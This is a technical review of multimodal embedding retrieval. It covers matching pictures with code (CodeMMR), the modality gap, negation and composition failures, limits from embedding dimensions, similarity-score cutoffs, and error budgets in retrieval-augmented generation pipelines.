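Accuracy depends mostly on the kind of picture. In a 2026 test, a model trained to match pictures with code ranked the right match first for every UML diagram (a standard type of diagram for describing software) and for about 97% of web pages. For vector graphics, which store a picture as a list of shapes and coordinates, it did so only 7% to 17% of the time.

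### A test and a model for pictures and code

*CodeMMR* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces both a test, MMCoIR, and a model, also called CodeMMR. MMCoIR covers web pages, charts, vector graphics, schematic diagrams and UML diagrams, with code in eight languages, including HTML, Python and LaTeX. Each item pairs a picture with the code that draws it. Given one of the two, the model ranks candidates of the other kind. Hit@1 is how often the correct match ranks first.

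CodeMMR starts from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM that Alibaba released in 2024. Geng and colleagues left its vision encoder unchanged and trained small adapters on the language model with a contrastive loss and some hard negatives. They cut all text, including code, after 256 tokens. Training took about 30 hours on eight GPUs and ran for 1,000 steps of 512 pairs, so the model saw at most 512,000 pairs, about a fifth of the 2.4 million available.

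CodeMMR's average Hit@1 over 16 tasks was 65.4%. The best existing model in the comparison, Meng's VLM2Vec-V2, scored 53.3%. Two versions of an older model, UniIR, scored lowest, at about 9%. Training UniIR on MMCoIR raised its score to about 37%, so training on pairs of pictures and code matters a great deal. Adding ordinary pairs of images and text to CodeMMR's training made almost no difference (65.2%). The comparison leaves out stronger general models from 2026, such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding and OpenEmbed, which might narrow the gap.

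The table gives Hit@1 for searches between pictures and code. The average code lengths come from the supplement to *CodeMMR* (2026).

| Type of picture (dataset) | Average code length, in tokens | CodeMMR, picture to code | CodeMMR, code to picture | VLM2Vec-V2, picture to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UML diagrams (PlantUML) | 120 and 236 (two sets) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Charts (Chart2Code) | 675 | 99.5% | not reported | 91.9% |
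| Web pages (Web2Code) | 409 | 97.9% | not reported | 85.0% |
| Web pages (WebSight) | 413 | 97.4% | 96.4% | 74.6% |
| Diagrams in LaTeX (DaTikZ) | 4,058 | 94.3% | 93.5% | 81.7% |
| Charts (ChartGen) | 244 | 84.9% | 83.3% | 62.1% |
| Vector graphics (SVGStack) | 1,765 | 16.7% | 14.9% | 7.8% |
| Vector graphics (MMSVG) | 2,648 (icons), 10,850 (illustrations) | 7.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

Searching from code to picture works about as well as searching from picture to code. Geng and colleagues write that code-to-picture search works better for vector graphics, but their results show no consistent difference.

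Some of the published figures can't be right. If each query has one correct answer, nDCG@10 can't be lower than Hit@1, because a correct answer in first place gets the maximum score on both. Yet the paper lists CodeMMR's Hit@1 on WebSight as 96.4 and its nDCG@10 as 92.8. For a model called LamRA, it lists a Hit@1 of 45.4 and an nDCG@10 of 100.0 on UML diagrams, even though an nDCG@10 of 100 would require the right answer to come first every time. Differences of a few points therefore deserve little weight, but errors like these probably don't explain the large gap between web pages and vector graphics.

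### Why vector graphics are hard

The code of a web page contains the words that appear on the page. But an SVG file, the usual format for vector graphics, might describe a heart icon with a few dozen coordinates and never use the word "heart". Two SVG files with very different coordinates can also draw nearly the same picture.

SVG code is also long. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model receives about a tenth of the average icon's code and about 2% of the average illustration's. When Geng and colleagues raised the limit during training from 128 to 512 tokens, the score on vector graphics rose from 7.5 to 13.7, but the score on schematic diagrams rose by only two points. Wu and Albreiki (2025) found in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* that the text encoders in such models tend to favour the beginning of the input, so raising the limit further may help less than the added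 length suggests.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The LaTeX diagrams in DaTikZ average 4,058 tokens, more than the SVG icons, yet CodeMMR matched 94% of them. A few very long files may inflate that average. LaTeX drawing code also contains the names of many shapes and the diagram's labels as readable text, which may make it easier to match.

In another MMSVG test, given a written description, CodeMMR ranked the right picture first 52.6% of the time but the right code first only 5.4% of the time. VLM2Vec-V2 scored 40.0% and 0.0%. Both models match descriptions with pictures reasonably well, which suggests that the weak point is their embeddings of the code.

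### Tasks outside the training data

Geng and colleagues also tested CodeMMR on three datasets it had not trained on. Some of the tasks combine two kinds of input in one query, which was new to the model.

| Query | Target | CodeMMR | Best model without MMCoIR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn sketch of a web page | Web page code | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Plotting code | Chart | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| Plotting code and an edit instruction | Edited chart | 27.1% | 15.7% |
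| Diagram | Diagram code | 94.4% | 87.4% |
| Diagram and an edit instruction | Diagram code | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Text | Diagram code | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the failure on sketches to the visual gap between a sketch and a finished page, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the sketches from that of long code. The web pages in this dataset average 24,433 tokens of code, about 60 times as many as those in WebSight, and the model receives about 1% of that. The 97% for short web pages may also not carry over to the much longer code of real websites.

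Adding an edit instruction such as "change the line colour to red" to a code query cuts the share of searches that rank the right chart first from 100% to 27.1%. The query's embedding has to match a chart slightly different from the one the code draws, and the unedited chart or one with another edit may be just as close. CodeMMR's nDCG@10 on this task was 43.2, which implies that the right chart was in the top ten for between 53% and 83% of queries, so a person who looks through ten results would usually find it.

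CodeMMR scored higher on edited diagrams, at 88.0%, but this test has only 200 queries, and a model with no training on code search scored almost as high. If the candidates include only one version of each diagram, a model can succeed by matching the diagram and ignoring the instruction.

The 8.6% for text may partly reflect the queries. Geng and colleagues describe the text in this dataset as editing or repair instructions, and some of it may not contain enough information to identify one diagram.

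### How much of the success is matching words?

A chart titled "Rainfall in Bergen, 2024" usually comes from a script that contains the same title. Geng and colleagues suggest that UML diagrams score highly because their code is short and relies heavily on matching text. The ranking of datasets broadly fits this explanation, since CodeMMR does best where picture and code share many words and worst on vector graphics, which often contain no words.

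However, the reported experiments don't include a version with the words removed from the pictures. They also compare only embedding models, not a simple program that extracts the words from a screenshot with optical character recognition (OCR) and searches the code for them. If such a program also scored near 100% on UML diagrams, the shared embedding space would be adding little there.

Research on finding charts from written queries gives a rough idea of how much visible words matter. In *Boosting Text-to-Chart Retrieval through Training with Synthesized Semantic Insights*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) searched 21,862 charts using either their OCR-extracted text or the picture itself. With specific queries, CLIP ranked the right chart first 32.8% of the time using the text and 12.3% using the picture. Long-CLIP-L, a larger model, did better with the picture (41.0%) than with the text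 (23.9%). With vaguer queries, such as a request for a pie chart that compares sales methods, Long-CLIP-L scored 38.9% with the picture and 13.8% with the text. Larger models evidently use layout and chart type as well as words.

This comparison is only approximate because the two kinds of search apparently used different queries. The percentages for extracted text correspond to whole numbers out of 247 queries, while those for pictures correspond to whole numbers out of 195 specific queries and 131 vague ones.

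Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of cutting off the edges of a chart during image preparation, since titles and axis labels are usually there. Long-CLIP-B found the right chart in its top ten 98.3% of the time with the whole chart and 87.3% with the usual central crop. Cropping did not hurt results on photographs of city streets.

A stricter test would include wrong answers that contain the same words as the right one. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) does this for searches from text to code. Its collection includes copies of each correct program with a single edit that changes what the program does, as confirmed by running the code. An equivalent test for pictures could include two scripts that plot the same data with the same labels, one as bars and the other as a line.

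### Finding the code behind a bug report

Matching is harder when the picture shows a symptom instead of the code's complete output. *MM-IssueLoc* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 652 real reports from software projects, with 1,050 attached images such as screenshots, error messages and faulty renderings. A system had to find the source files that developers changed to fix each problem, and it succeeded only if all of them were in its top five results.

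Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B succeeded on 32.1% of reports, and a version that Zhan and colleagues trained on similar reports succeeded on 32.8%. Keyword search, which used only the text, succeeded on 21.0%. GPT-5.2, working as an agent that could open and search the project's files, did best, with 39.0%.

The images contributed fairly little. Removing them lowered the trained embedding model's score by 4.4 points and changed the scores of the two agents built on the OpenHands software by less than a point. The embedding model did better on screenshots of code (36.9%) than on faulty renderings (25.9%), which would fit with it relying on words. But each group has only about 85 reports, so the difference could be due to chance.

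### Describing the picture first

A VLM can describe a picture in words, so that an ordinary text search can match the description, rather than the picture itself, with code. This approach works well for document pages. In *SERVAL* (Nguyen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a VLM summarised each page and copied out all its text and numbers, and a text model then embedded these descriptions. The method scored 63.4 on nDCG@5, against 62.7 for the best model trained to search page images directly. Improving the text model helped more than improving the VLM.

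*Retrieval or Representation?* (Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) found that even plain keyword search gained up to 31.1 points on pages full of figures when given better transcriptions and short descriptions of the figures. On expert-level questions in *MRMR* (2025), a text model with image captions scored 54.1 on nDCG@10, compared with 48.1 for a leading multimodal embedding model. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (Ntinou, Xenos and Ouali, 2025) reports similar success with general images.

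Descriptions can also make search worse. In *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), generated captions added noise for search models designed to reason about a query. Describing both the query and the items being searched can also fail because two descriptions of the same thing may use different words. In *mRAG* (2025), matching captions with captions gave low accuracy.

The closest evidence for code comes from Zhan and colleagues, who replaced the images in each bug report with a structured description listing visible text, error messages, interface elements and likely function names. They then tested three VLMs in two programs that search a project's files and measured how often the top five results included all the right files.

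| Program and model | Images | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLess, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| AgentLess, GPT-5.2 | 28.2% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| AgentLess, Qwen3.5-122B | 28.1% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| LocAgent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| LocAgent, GPT-5.2 | 19.1% | 16.1% | 20.9% |
| LocAgent, Qwen3.5-122B | 25.7% | 35.0% | 23.4% |

The description beat the images in four of the six cases, and adding the images back clearly helped in only one. Small differences mean little here, because the paper reports a score of 29.6% for AgentLess with GPT-5.2 and images in another table, 1.4 points higher than in this comparison.

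It's less clear that describing a picture in words first would help find the code that drew it. CodeMMR found diagram code 94.4% of the time from the picture and 8.6% from text, so a loose description would probably be a poor substitute. A description that copies every label and number exactly might do much better, especially with a text model built for code. Searching for plotting scripts from written chart descriptions would be a more direct test. MMCoIR includes such searches, but the paper's main results leave them out.

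In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, VLMs took between 0.26 and 1.61 seconds to describe each image on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. That is a short delay if the picture is the query, but describing a collection of 100,000 pictures at those speeds would take between 7 and 45 hours.

### Drawing the code first

A search system can also run the code, save the picture it draws, and compare pictures with pictures. *Vision2Code* (2026) uses this comparison as one way to score code that a model has written to reproduce an image. Software renders the code, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B embeds both pictures, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A search system would render each file once and store the picture's embedding with a link to the code.

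Rendering code and searching the resulting pictures looks most promising for vector graphics. Given a description, CodeMMR found the right SVG picture about ten times as often as the right SVG code, and any web browser can render an SVG file. Plotting scripts are harder to render because they may need data files or old library versions that are no longer available, and unfamiliar code has to be run in an isolated environment. Files that won't run and code that draws nothing still have to be searched as text.

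## What does a similarity score miss?

An embedding model condenses each item into one list of numbers, and a similarity score compares two lists. The score misses whatever the lists leave out, and it can also reflect things the searcher doesn't care about, such as whether an item is a picture or a paragraph. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest open embedding models of 2026, scored 83.5 on searches through images of document pages but 47.2 when the collection also contained text. On a test of small details in large photographs, the same model picked the right caption 45.5% of the time, where guessing would give 36%.

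### Pictures and text in one collection

Image embeddings tend to gather in one region of the shared space and text embeddings in another, which researchers call the modality gap. The gap persists through training because the usual loss compares a query only with candidates of one kind. If a model lowers every image's similarity to a text query by 0.2, the numerator and denominator of the InfoNCE formula shrink by the same factor and the loss stays the same. Training therefore doesn't make an image's score comparable with a paragraph's.

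Suppose someone searches for "Mount Fuji" in a collection of three items: a photograph of the mountain, a paragraph about it, and the unrelated sentence "This is a great paper". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each embedding has one part for content and one part that marks the item as text or image, and that

score = 0.36 × match in content + 0.64 if both items are text

| Item | Match in content | Score | Score with the marker removed |
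|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph about Mount Fuji | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| "This is a great paper" | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Photograph of Mount Fuji | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.9 |

The photograph matches the query best but ranks last. If the collection held only photographs, their scores would all lack the same 0.64, so their order would be right. A model can therefore do very well on tests that search one kind of item at a time and still fail on a mixed collection.

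The example of the unrelated sentence comes from *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, where Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same text. CLIP's nDCG@10 was 0.22 when every document was text, 0.02 when 99% were screenshots and 0.36 when all were screenshots. The score was lowest at 99% because the few remaining text documents ranked above the screenshots. The last column of the table shows their remedy, GR-CLIP. It subtracts the average text embedding from every text and the average image embedding from every image. On their own test of mixed collections, this raised the average score of Google's SigLIP from 0.41 to 0.67.

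Newer models have the same problem. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, tested models on six collections of page images, then merged the collections into one pool where some pages appeared as images, some as written descriptions and some as an image with a summary.

| Model | Images only, nDCG@10 | Mixed pool, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 with GR-CLIP | 47.9 | 36.0 |
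| Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small | 77.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B after Trident training | 80.5 | 73.9 |

The mixed pool is also larger, which would lower the scores somewhat, but a separate experiment shows that size isn't the main cause. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to a collection of images, accuracy fell sharply, but adding the same number of irrelevant images lowered it only a little.

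The proposed remedy, Trident, gives each training query three right answers: the page image, its description, and the image with a summary. The loss compares all three with the wrong answers in a single InfoNCE sum and is lowest when the three share the probability equally. Most of the gain comes from the three-way training data, since a version without the new loss reached 66.4 on the mixed pool.

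*Generalized Contrastive Learning for Universal Multimodal Retrieval* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the problem in VISTA, a small model that can also embed an image and a text together. Given a caption, VISTA ranked the right photograph in its top five 50.7% of the time when it searched only photographs from the same dataset. When it searched a pool that mixed many datasets and kinds of item, the right photograph was in its top 50 only 2.7% of the time.

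Their method, GCL, needs only ordinary pairs of images and captions. It makes a third embedding from each pair by combining the two, then extends the InfoNCE sum so that the wrong answers include images, texts and combined items. A matching image must now score higher than irrelevant text as well as irrelevant images, so the loss rises if images score consistently lower than text. GCL raised the 2.7% to 38.9%, and the average over 16 kinds of search from 21.2% to 34.1%. Ordinary contrastive training on the same pairs raised that average only to 24.7%, so the extended sum accounts for most of the gain. Even with GCL, when searching the shared pool, the right fashion product was in the top 50 for just 4.3% of text queries.

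The distance between the image and text regions is a poor guide to how much their separation harms search. The cosine similarity between VISTA's average image embedding and its average text embedding rose only from 0.880 to 0.888 after GCL, yet searches for photographs improved fourteenfold. Developers therefore learn more from running searches on a mixed collection than from plotting the embeddings. Those who can't retrain a model can search images and text separately and merge the two lists by rank instead of by score.

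### Small details in large pictures

Clipstral condenses about 4,500 patch vectors from a photograph of 2246×1583 pixels into a single embedding of 1,024 numbers. A statue that covers ten patches supplies only a small fraction of those vectors, so the embedding may retain little information about it.

Mistral's *Clipstral* report introduces V\*-classification, a test of this weakness. It has 191 photographs of about that size, each with one right caption and one to three wrong ones. A photograph's captions all describe the same scene and differ in a single detail, such as whether the statues on a distant bridge are golden or white. The model picks the caption with the highest similarity to the photograph. Mistral also tested the models on crops that show only the area around the detail.

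| | Full photograph | Crop around the detail |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Clipstral | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| PE-Core-L | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Guessing | 36.0% | 36.0% |

All 14 models scored within ten points of guessing on the full photographs. With 191 items, the sampling error is about 3.5 points, so Clipstral's 40.3% could easily be luck. Clipstral's 27-point gain on the crops must come from removing the rest of the scene, because the crops have the same pixel density as the originals. PE-Core-L's score is also misleading, because the model processes only the first 32 tokens of a caption, and the deciding detail often comes later in these long captions.

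When a search system indexes a large photograph, the important detail could be anywhere in it. The system could cut each photograph into overlapping tiles and embed every tile, but this makes the index many times larger and gives irrelevant items more chances to match.

### Who does what, and what is absent

Even with the crops, the best models chose the wrong caption about a third of the time. This may be partly because the captions share nearly all their words. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) illustrates the problem with "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog". These captions contain the same words, so a model that effectively treats a sentence as a bag of words gives them almost the same score for any picture.

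Contrastive training gives a model little reason to learn the difference between "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". A random batch almost never contains both captions, so a model can find the right one by recognising a dog, a cat and a chase. It also has little reason to learn which property belongs to which object. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) gives an example from an older test called ARO, in which a model has to tell "a crouching cat and an open door" from "an open cat and a crouching door".

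The best-known test of this kind, Winoground (2022), has 400 pairs of images and captions that use the same words in a different order. The original CLIP did barely better than guessing. A more recent test, the V\*-classification crops, measures how well embedding models distinguish captions that differ in one phrase. Thirteen of the 14 models scored between 54% and 68%, which is far better than guessing but far worse than people.

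Those scores don't show why a model failed. It may not have recognised the colour gold, or it may have recognised gold and white but attached them to the wrong objects. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) criticises most tests of composition for reporting a single accuracy figure for both kinds of failure. It also summarises earlier tests, which found that models have more trouble with a wrong relation, such as "behind" for "in front of", than with a wrong object or property, and that their accuracy falls steadily as a caption names more things.

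Similarity scores can also miss negation. In a search for "a beach without a dog", the word "dog" can pull the query's embedding towards pictures of dogs. Captions usually describe what a picture shows, so few training examples include words that signal absence. A good search has to rank the beaches with dogs, which *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) calls the "confusing set", below the beaches without. CLIP models often return pictures that contain what the query excluded, according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

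A developer can often avoid the problem by splitting the query in two and subtracting part of the unwanted score:

score = s(beach) − 0.5 × s(dog)

Suppose an empty beach scores 0.30 for "beach" and 0.12 for "dog", and a beach with a dog scores 0.29 and 0.27. Subtracting half the "dog" score from the "beach" score gives 0.24 for the empty beach and 0.155 for the beach with a dog, so the empty beach now has a clear lead. The right weight for the "dog" score depends on the model, and a large weight would start to favour pictures unrelated to dogs or beaches.

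Some more refined methods also need no retraining. *SpaceVLM* (2025) changes the scoring rule for negated queries and leaves other searches unchanged. With this rule, negated queries sometimes did better than ordinary queries did with the original model, because naming what should be absent helps to separate similar pictures. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem* finds a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds to negation and moves the query along it. Both results suggest that the embedding space already holds much of the information needed to handle negation.

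These studies concern CLIP-type models, and embedding models built on VLMs may handle negation better. A developer can test this with the template from *MRMR*, which pairs each of 200 photographs with four descriptions of the form "The image includes a, b, c, but no d". The model has to find the one false description, and matching words isn't enough because that description names much the same objects as the true ones.

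### A picture plus an instruction

Some searches combine a picture with text, such as a photograph of a jacket and "the same in green". A model that embeds both together can learn to rely on only one of them, which Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MCA*, call a modality shortcut. In one of their examples, the query was a photograph of a car with an instruction to put up the convertible roof, remove the snow and place the car on flat asphalt. The model returned a picture much like the original, without following the instruction.

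If the photograph alone is enough to pick the right answer from a training batch, the loss is already close to zero and the model gains little by using the text. Wu and colleagues add two terms to the loss. The first is

s(part, target) − s(whole query, target)

for each part of the query, so training lowers the loss by bringing the whole query closer to the target than the photograph or the text alone. The second keeps the embedding of the whole query close to a blend of the embeddings of its parts.

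Trained with or without the two terms, Qwen2-VL-2B ranked the right item first 73.2% of the time on datasets like those used in training. On unfamiliar datasets, the new terms raised the score from 54.2% to 57.4%, and on FashionIQ's garment searches from 15.6% to 19.3%. A test on familiar data alone can therefore hide the shortcut. The method also needs careful tuning. With images shrunk to 128×128 pixels, the new terms raised the score on unfamiliar datasets from 42.5% to 48.1% when weighted strongly, but lowered it to 37.6% when weighted very weakly.

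More recent models still find these queries hard, as the low scores of EmbeddingGemma 2 on FashionIQ and of CodeMMR on edited charts show.

### The same item or only a similar one

A mechanic who photographs a broken bolt needs an exact replacement, because a similar one may not fit. The caption "steel bolt" describes thousands of different bolts, so a model trained on captions may score two different bolts as very similar.

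*Visual Product Search Benchmark* (Govindappa, 2026) tests image search models on real catalogues from customers of nyris, a company that sells visual product search and employs Govindappa. The hardest collection has 12,531 fasteners, many of which differ only slightly in shape or size. The catalogue contains 16 computer renderings of each, and the queries are 3,624 photographs taken in industrial settings. The best general model, Meta's DINOv3, ranked the right fastener first for 26.4% of the photographs, and nyris's own model did so for 63.4%.

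This gap probably overstates what specialised training can achieve elsewhere. A company's own model has an advantage on data from its own business, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the catalogues are private. DINOv3 also received smaller images, at 224×224 pixels rather than 336×336. The search is hard because the model has to both tell near-identical parts apart and match a photograph with a rendering.

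Even a specialised nyris model put the right car part first in only 32.5% of searches, against 28.2% for the best general model. On a home-improvement catalogue, nyris's general-purpose model scored 29.0%, about four points above its closest rival. That general model scored much higher on public datasets of shop photographs (77.1% and 86.9%), so a good result on those is weak evidence of how well a model will find spare parts.

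The number of dimensions doesn't explain the differences. The nyris model uses 768 numbers per image and, on average, beat Gemini Embedding 2, which uses 3,072. More numbers can't help if the model never learned to encode the length of a thread.

### How many sets of results can one vector return?

The number of dimensions in an embedding also limits which combinations of images a search can return. An embedding of two numbers, scaled to length 1, is a point on a circle. If photographs A, B, C and D lie around the circle in that order, the two closest to any query are always neighbours. No query can therefore return A with C or B with D, which are two of the six possible pairs. More dimensions allow more combinations, but with any fixed number, some become impossible as the collection and the number of results grow.

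Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated a minimum. Suppose a collection has n items and every possible set of k items has to be the top k for some query, with each item in the set scoring at least 2γ higher than every item outside it. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items. The proof works by packing balls into a space. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All the balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. With γ = 0.1, the minimum numbers of dimensions are:

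| Items in the collection | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The minimum number of dimensions depends little on the size of the collection and much more on the number of results. Going from a million items to a billion adds only 29 dimensions for the top ten, but going from the top ten to the top 1,000 multiplies the minimum by more than 60. Real requirements are higher than this minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, 100 items needed more than 18 dimensions before every pair could be returned as the top two results, while the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small cases like this one, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions are enough to return any pair from about 4 million items.

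The LIMIT test has 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct profiles. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to rank 20% of the correct profiles in the top 100. In a version with only 46 profiles, none of the models ranked 60% of the correct profiles in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one request, answered every question correctly.

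However, the small version doesn't show that embeddings are too short, because its 46 profiles fit into 12 dimensions when researchers set the vectors directly, and the models have between 1,024 and 4,096. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that other studies also trace the difficulty of LIMIT to causes other than geometry. It also finds that on realistic tests, embedding models often do far worse than the positions of the document vectors would allow. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions the best possible embeddings need grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection, which fits the slow growth down each column of the table.

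So the number of dimensions is unlikely to be the main problem for a search that returns 10 or 20 pictures. It matters more for queries that ask for long lists or join unrelated conditions, such as every screenshot with a red button or a pie chart. Other search methods have different weaknesses. Keyword search got nearly everything right on LIMIT, but its score on the 46 profiles fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the words in them with synonyms, while the score of Qwen3's text embedding model fell by 39%.

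### What a score of 0.30 means

A similarity of 0.30 has no fixed meaning, because training sets only the differences between scores. Suppose the three closest items score 0.32, 0.28 and 0.27 in one search, and 0.12, 0.08 and 0.07 in another. At a temperature of 0.02, the InfoNCE formula gives the closest item a probability of 82% in both searches, even though the second collection may contain nothing relevant. The calculation is based on the assumption that one of the candidates is right, and a search always has a closest item, however far away it is.

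The same score also becomes weaker evidence of a match as a collection grows. Suppose the scores of irrelevant items follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that any one scores above 0.30 is about 1 in 30,000. In a collection of 1,000 items, a score above 0.30 is very probably a real match, but in a collection of a million, about 32 irrelevant items score that high. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but a cut-off that worked in a small trial can still let in many wrong results in a larger collection.

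High similarity scores at lower ranks don't by themselves show that those results are relevant, because a model that gave every item a score of 0.9 would produce the same pattern. GCL's scores stayed high at lower ranks, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that those results are still relevant. If anything, scores that stay flat down the list make it harder to decide where the relevant results end.

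Developers can find out what scores mean for their own collection by running two sets of searches, one with known right answers and one for things the collection doesn't contain. If the top score exceeds 0.34 in 10 of 200 searches with no right answer, a cut-off of 0.34 will let through a wrong result in about 5% of such searches. The searches with right answers show how many real matches the cut-off would reject. Each embedding model needs its own cut-off, and images and text need separate cut-offs even within the same model. Developers need to measure again when the collection grows substantially.

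## Where does a retrieve-then-read pipeline break?

A retrieve-then-read pipeline most often breaks because the search finds only part of the evidence. In a test from September 2026, GPT-4o answered 66% of questions correctly when researchers supplied the right articles and pictures, 24% with no evidence, and only 14% to 19% when it relied on a search system. Even much newer models also make mistakes when they read and cite evidence. GPT-5.4, for example, sometimes states the right price but cites the wrong table.

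Researchers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### One question, seven stages

Suppose a water company has 40,000 scanned pages of annual reports. An engineer asks, "Did the Harbour Road pumping station use more electricity in 2019 than in 2018?" The 2019 figure, 1,840 megawatt-hours, appears only above a bar in a chart. The 2018 figure, 1,620, is in another report, in a table that spans two pages.

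| Stage | An error it can introduce |
|---|---|
| Splitting the pages | The second half of the table loses its column headings |
| Embedding | The page's vector reflects energy use in general but not one bar in the chart |
| Search | The results include the right table from the wrong year |
| Reranking | A page of text that repeats "Harbour Road" moves above the page with the chart |
| Reading | The model reads 1,840 as 1,340 |
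| Answering | The model finds no 2018 figure and supplies a plausible one |
| Citing | The figures are right, but the citation points to the wrong page |

Most of these errors carry through to the end.

Errors from splitting are hard to measure because, according to *LFRAG* (2026), most tests search for whole pages and don't label the blocks within them. Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) found in *ViDoRe V3* that cutting pages into chunks did not improve searches of extracted text. Keeping several versions of the same material can help. The system in *BayesRAG* (2026) searches text passages, cropped figures and whole-page screenshots. Its recall fell by 10.3 percentage points without the screenshots, 14.0 without the cropped figures and 16.1 without the text.

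Search also scores higher on easy tests than on realistic ones. *NanoVDR* (2026) reports that the best models scored above 90 on the first version of the ViDoRe test but 57 to 59 on the third, which has questions that people wrote without seeing the pages. Scores on the third version also fell steadily as the number of relevant pages grew, so search will probably do worse on a question that needs two reports.

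### The error budget

A simple formula separates search errors from reading errors:

accuracy = R·a + (1 − R)·b

R is recall, the share of questions for which the search returns the evidence. The reader's accuracy is a when the evidence is present and b when it is absent. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Invented case | R | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.695 |
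| Retrieve more items | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.6225 |
| Perfect search | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Perfect reading | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.865 |

At the starting point, the evidence is present and the reader succeeds in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases. Lucky or remembered answers add 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%. Retrieving more items raises recall by ten points but lowers overall accuracy, because readers tend to do worse when a request contains more images. The extra items are worthwhile here only if a, the reader's accuracy when the evidence is present, stays above about 0.726.

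By the same formula, one more point of recall adds a − b = 0.70 points of accuracy, and one more point of reading accuracy adds R = 0.85 points. Better reading therefore helps slightly more in this case, even though 15% of searches fail.

For a question that needs two pages, R is the probability that the search finds both. If it finds each page 85% of the time, independently, R drops to 0.85² = 0.7225 and accuracy to about 61%.

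The value of b depends on the question and the collection. The engineer's question has a yes-or-no answer, so a guess is right about half the time. A b of 0.50 would raise accuracy from 69.5% to 75.5% without any improvement in the system. Models may also remember published material from training. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) found that accuracy on questions with incomplete evidence differed sharply between collections, and that raw accuracy overstates the contribution of search when the documents are widely available. A pipeline that does well on Wikipedia may therefore do worse on a company's private scans.

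### Is the search or the reader at fault?

Researchers can estimate each part of the budget by testing the same reader with no evidence, with search results, and with the right evidence. The table shows the share of fully correct answers in three such tests.

| Test and reader | No evidence | Search results | Right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossModalQA, GPT-4o | 24.3% | 14.2% to 19.2% | 66.1% |
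| Double-Bench, one-step questions, GPT-4o | 10.9% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| MultiHop-RAG (text only), Gemini 3 Flash | not in the comparison | 38% to 70% | 80% |

*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,863 questions about 4,987 Wikipedia articles and 4,431 images. Answering one may mean identifying a building from a description of its appearance, finding a related building in an article, and then checking a detail in a picture of the second building. The search system M²RAG returned at least one relevant item in its top five for 71.0% of questions, but on average its top five contained only 32.2% of the items needed. A developer who tracked only the first figure would think the search worked well.

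The search results made GPT-4o less accurate than it was on its own. Complete evidence helps it a lot, so partial or irrelevant evidence must have made it less accurate than it would be with no evidence. Part of M²RAG's deficit probably comes from strict scoring, which fails any answer containing an unsupported extra fact. On a measure that gives partial credit, M²RAG scored 27.5 and GPT-4o alone 27.6. The other search system, mKG-RAG, still scored below GPT-4o alone, at 20.1 and 22.1 for its two versions.

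Even with all the right evidence, GPT-4o scored only 29.2% on questions that require comparing a set of pictures, so better search alone wouldn't fix every failure. Cai and colleagues conclude that accurate search matters more than a stronger reader model, but they base this on comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini. A reader model from late 2026 might do considerably better on the picture-set questions.

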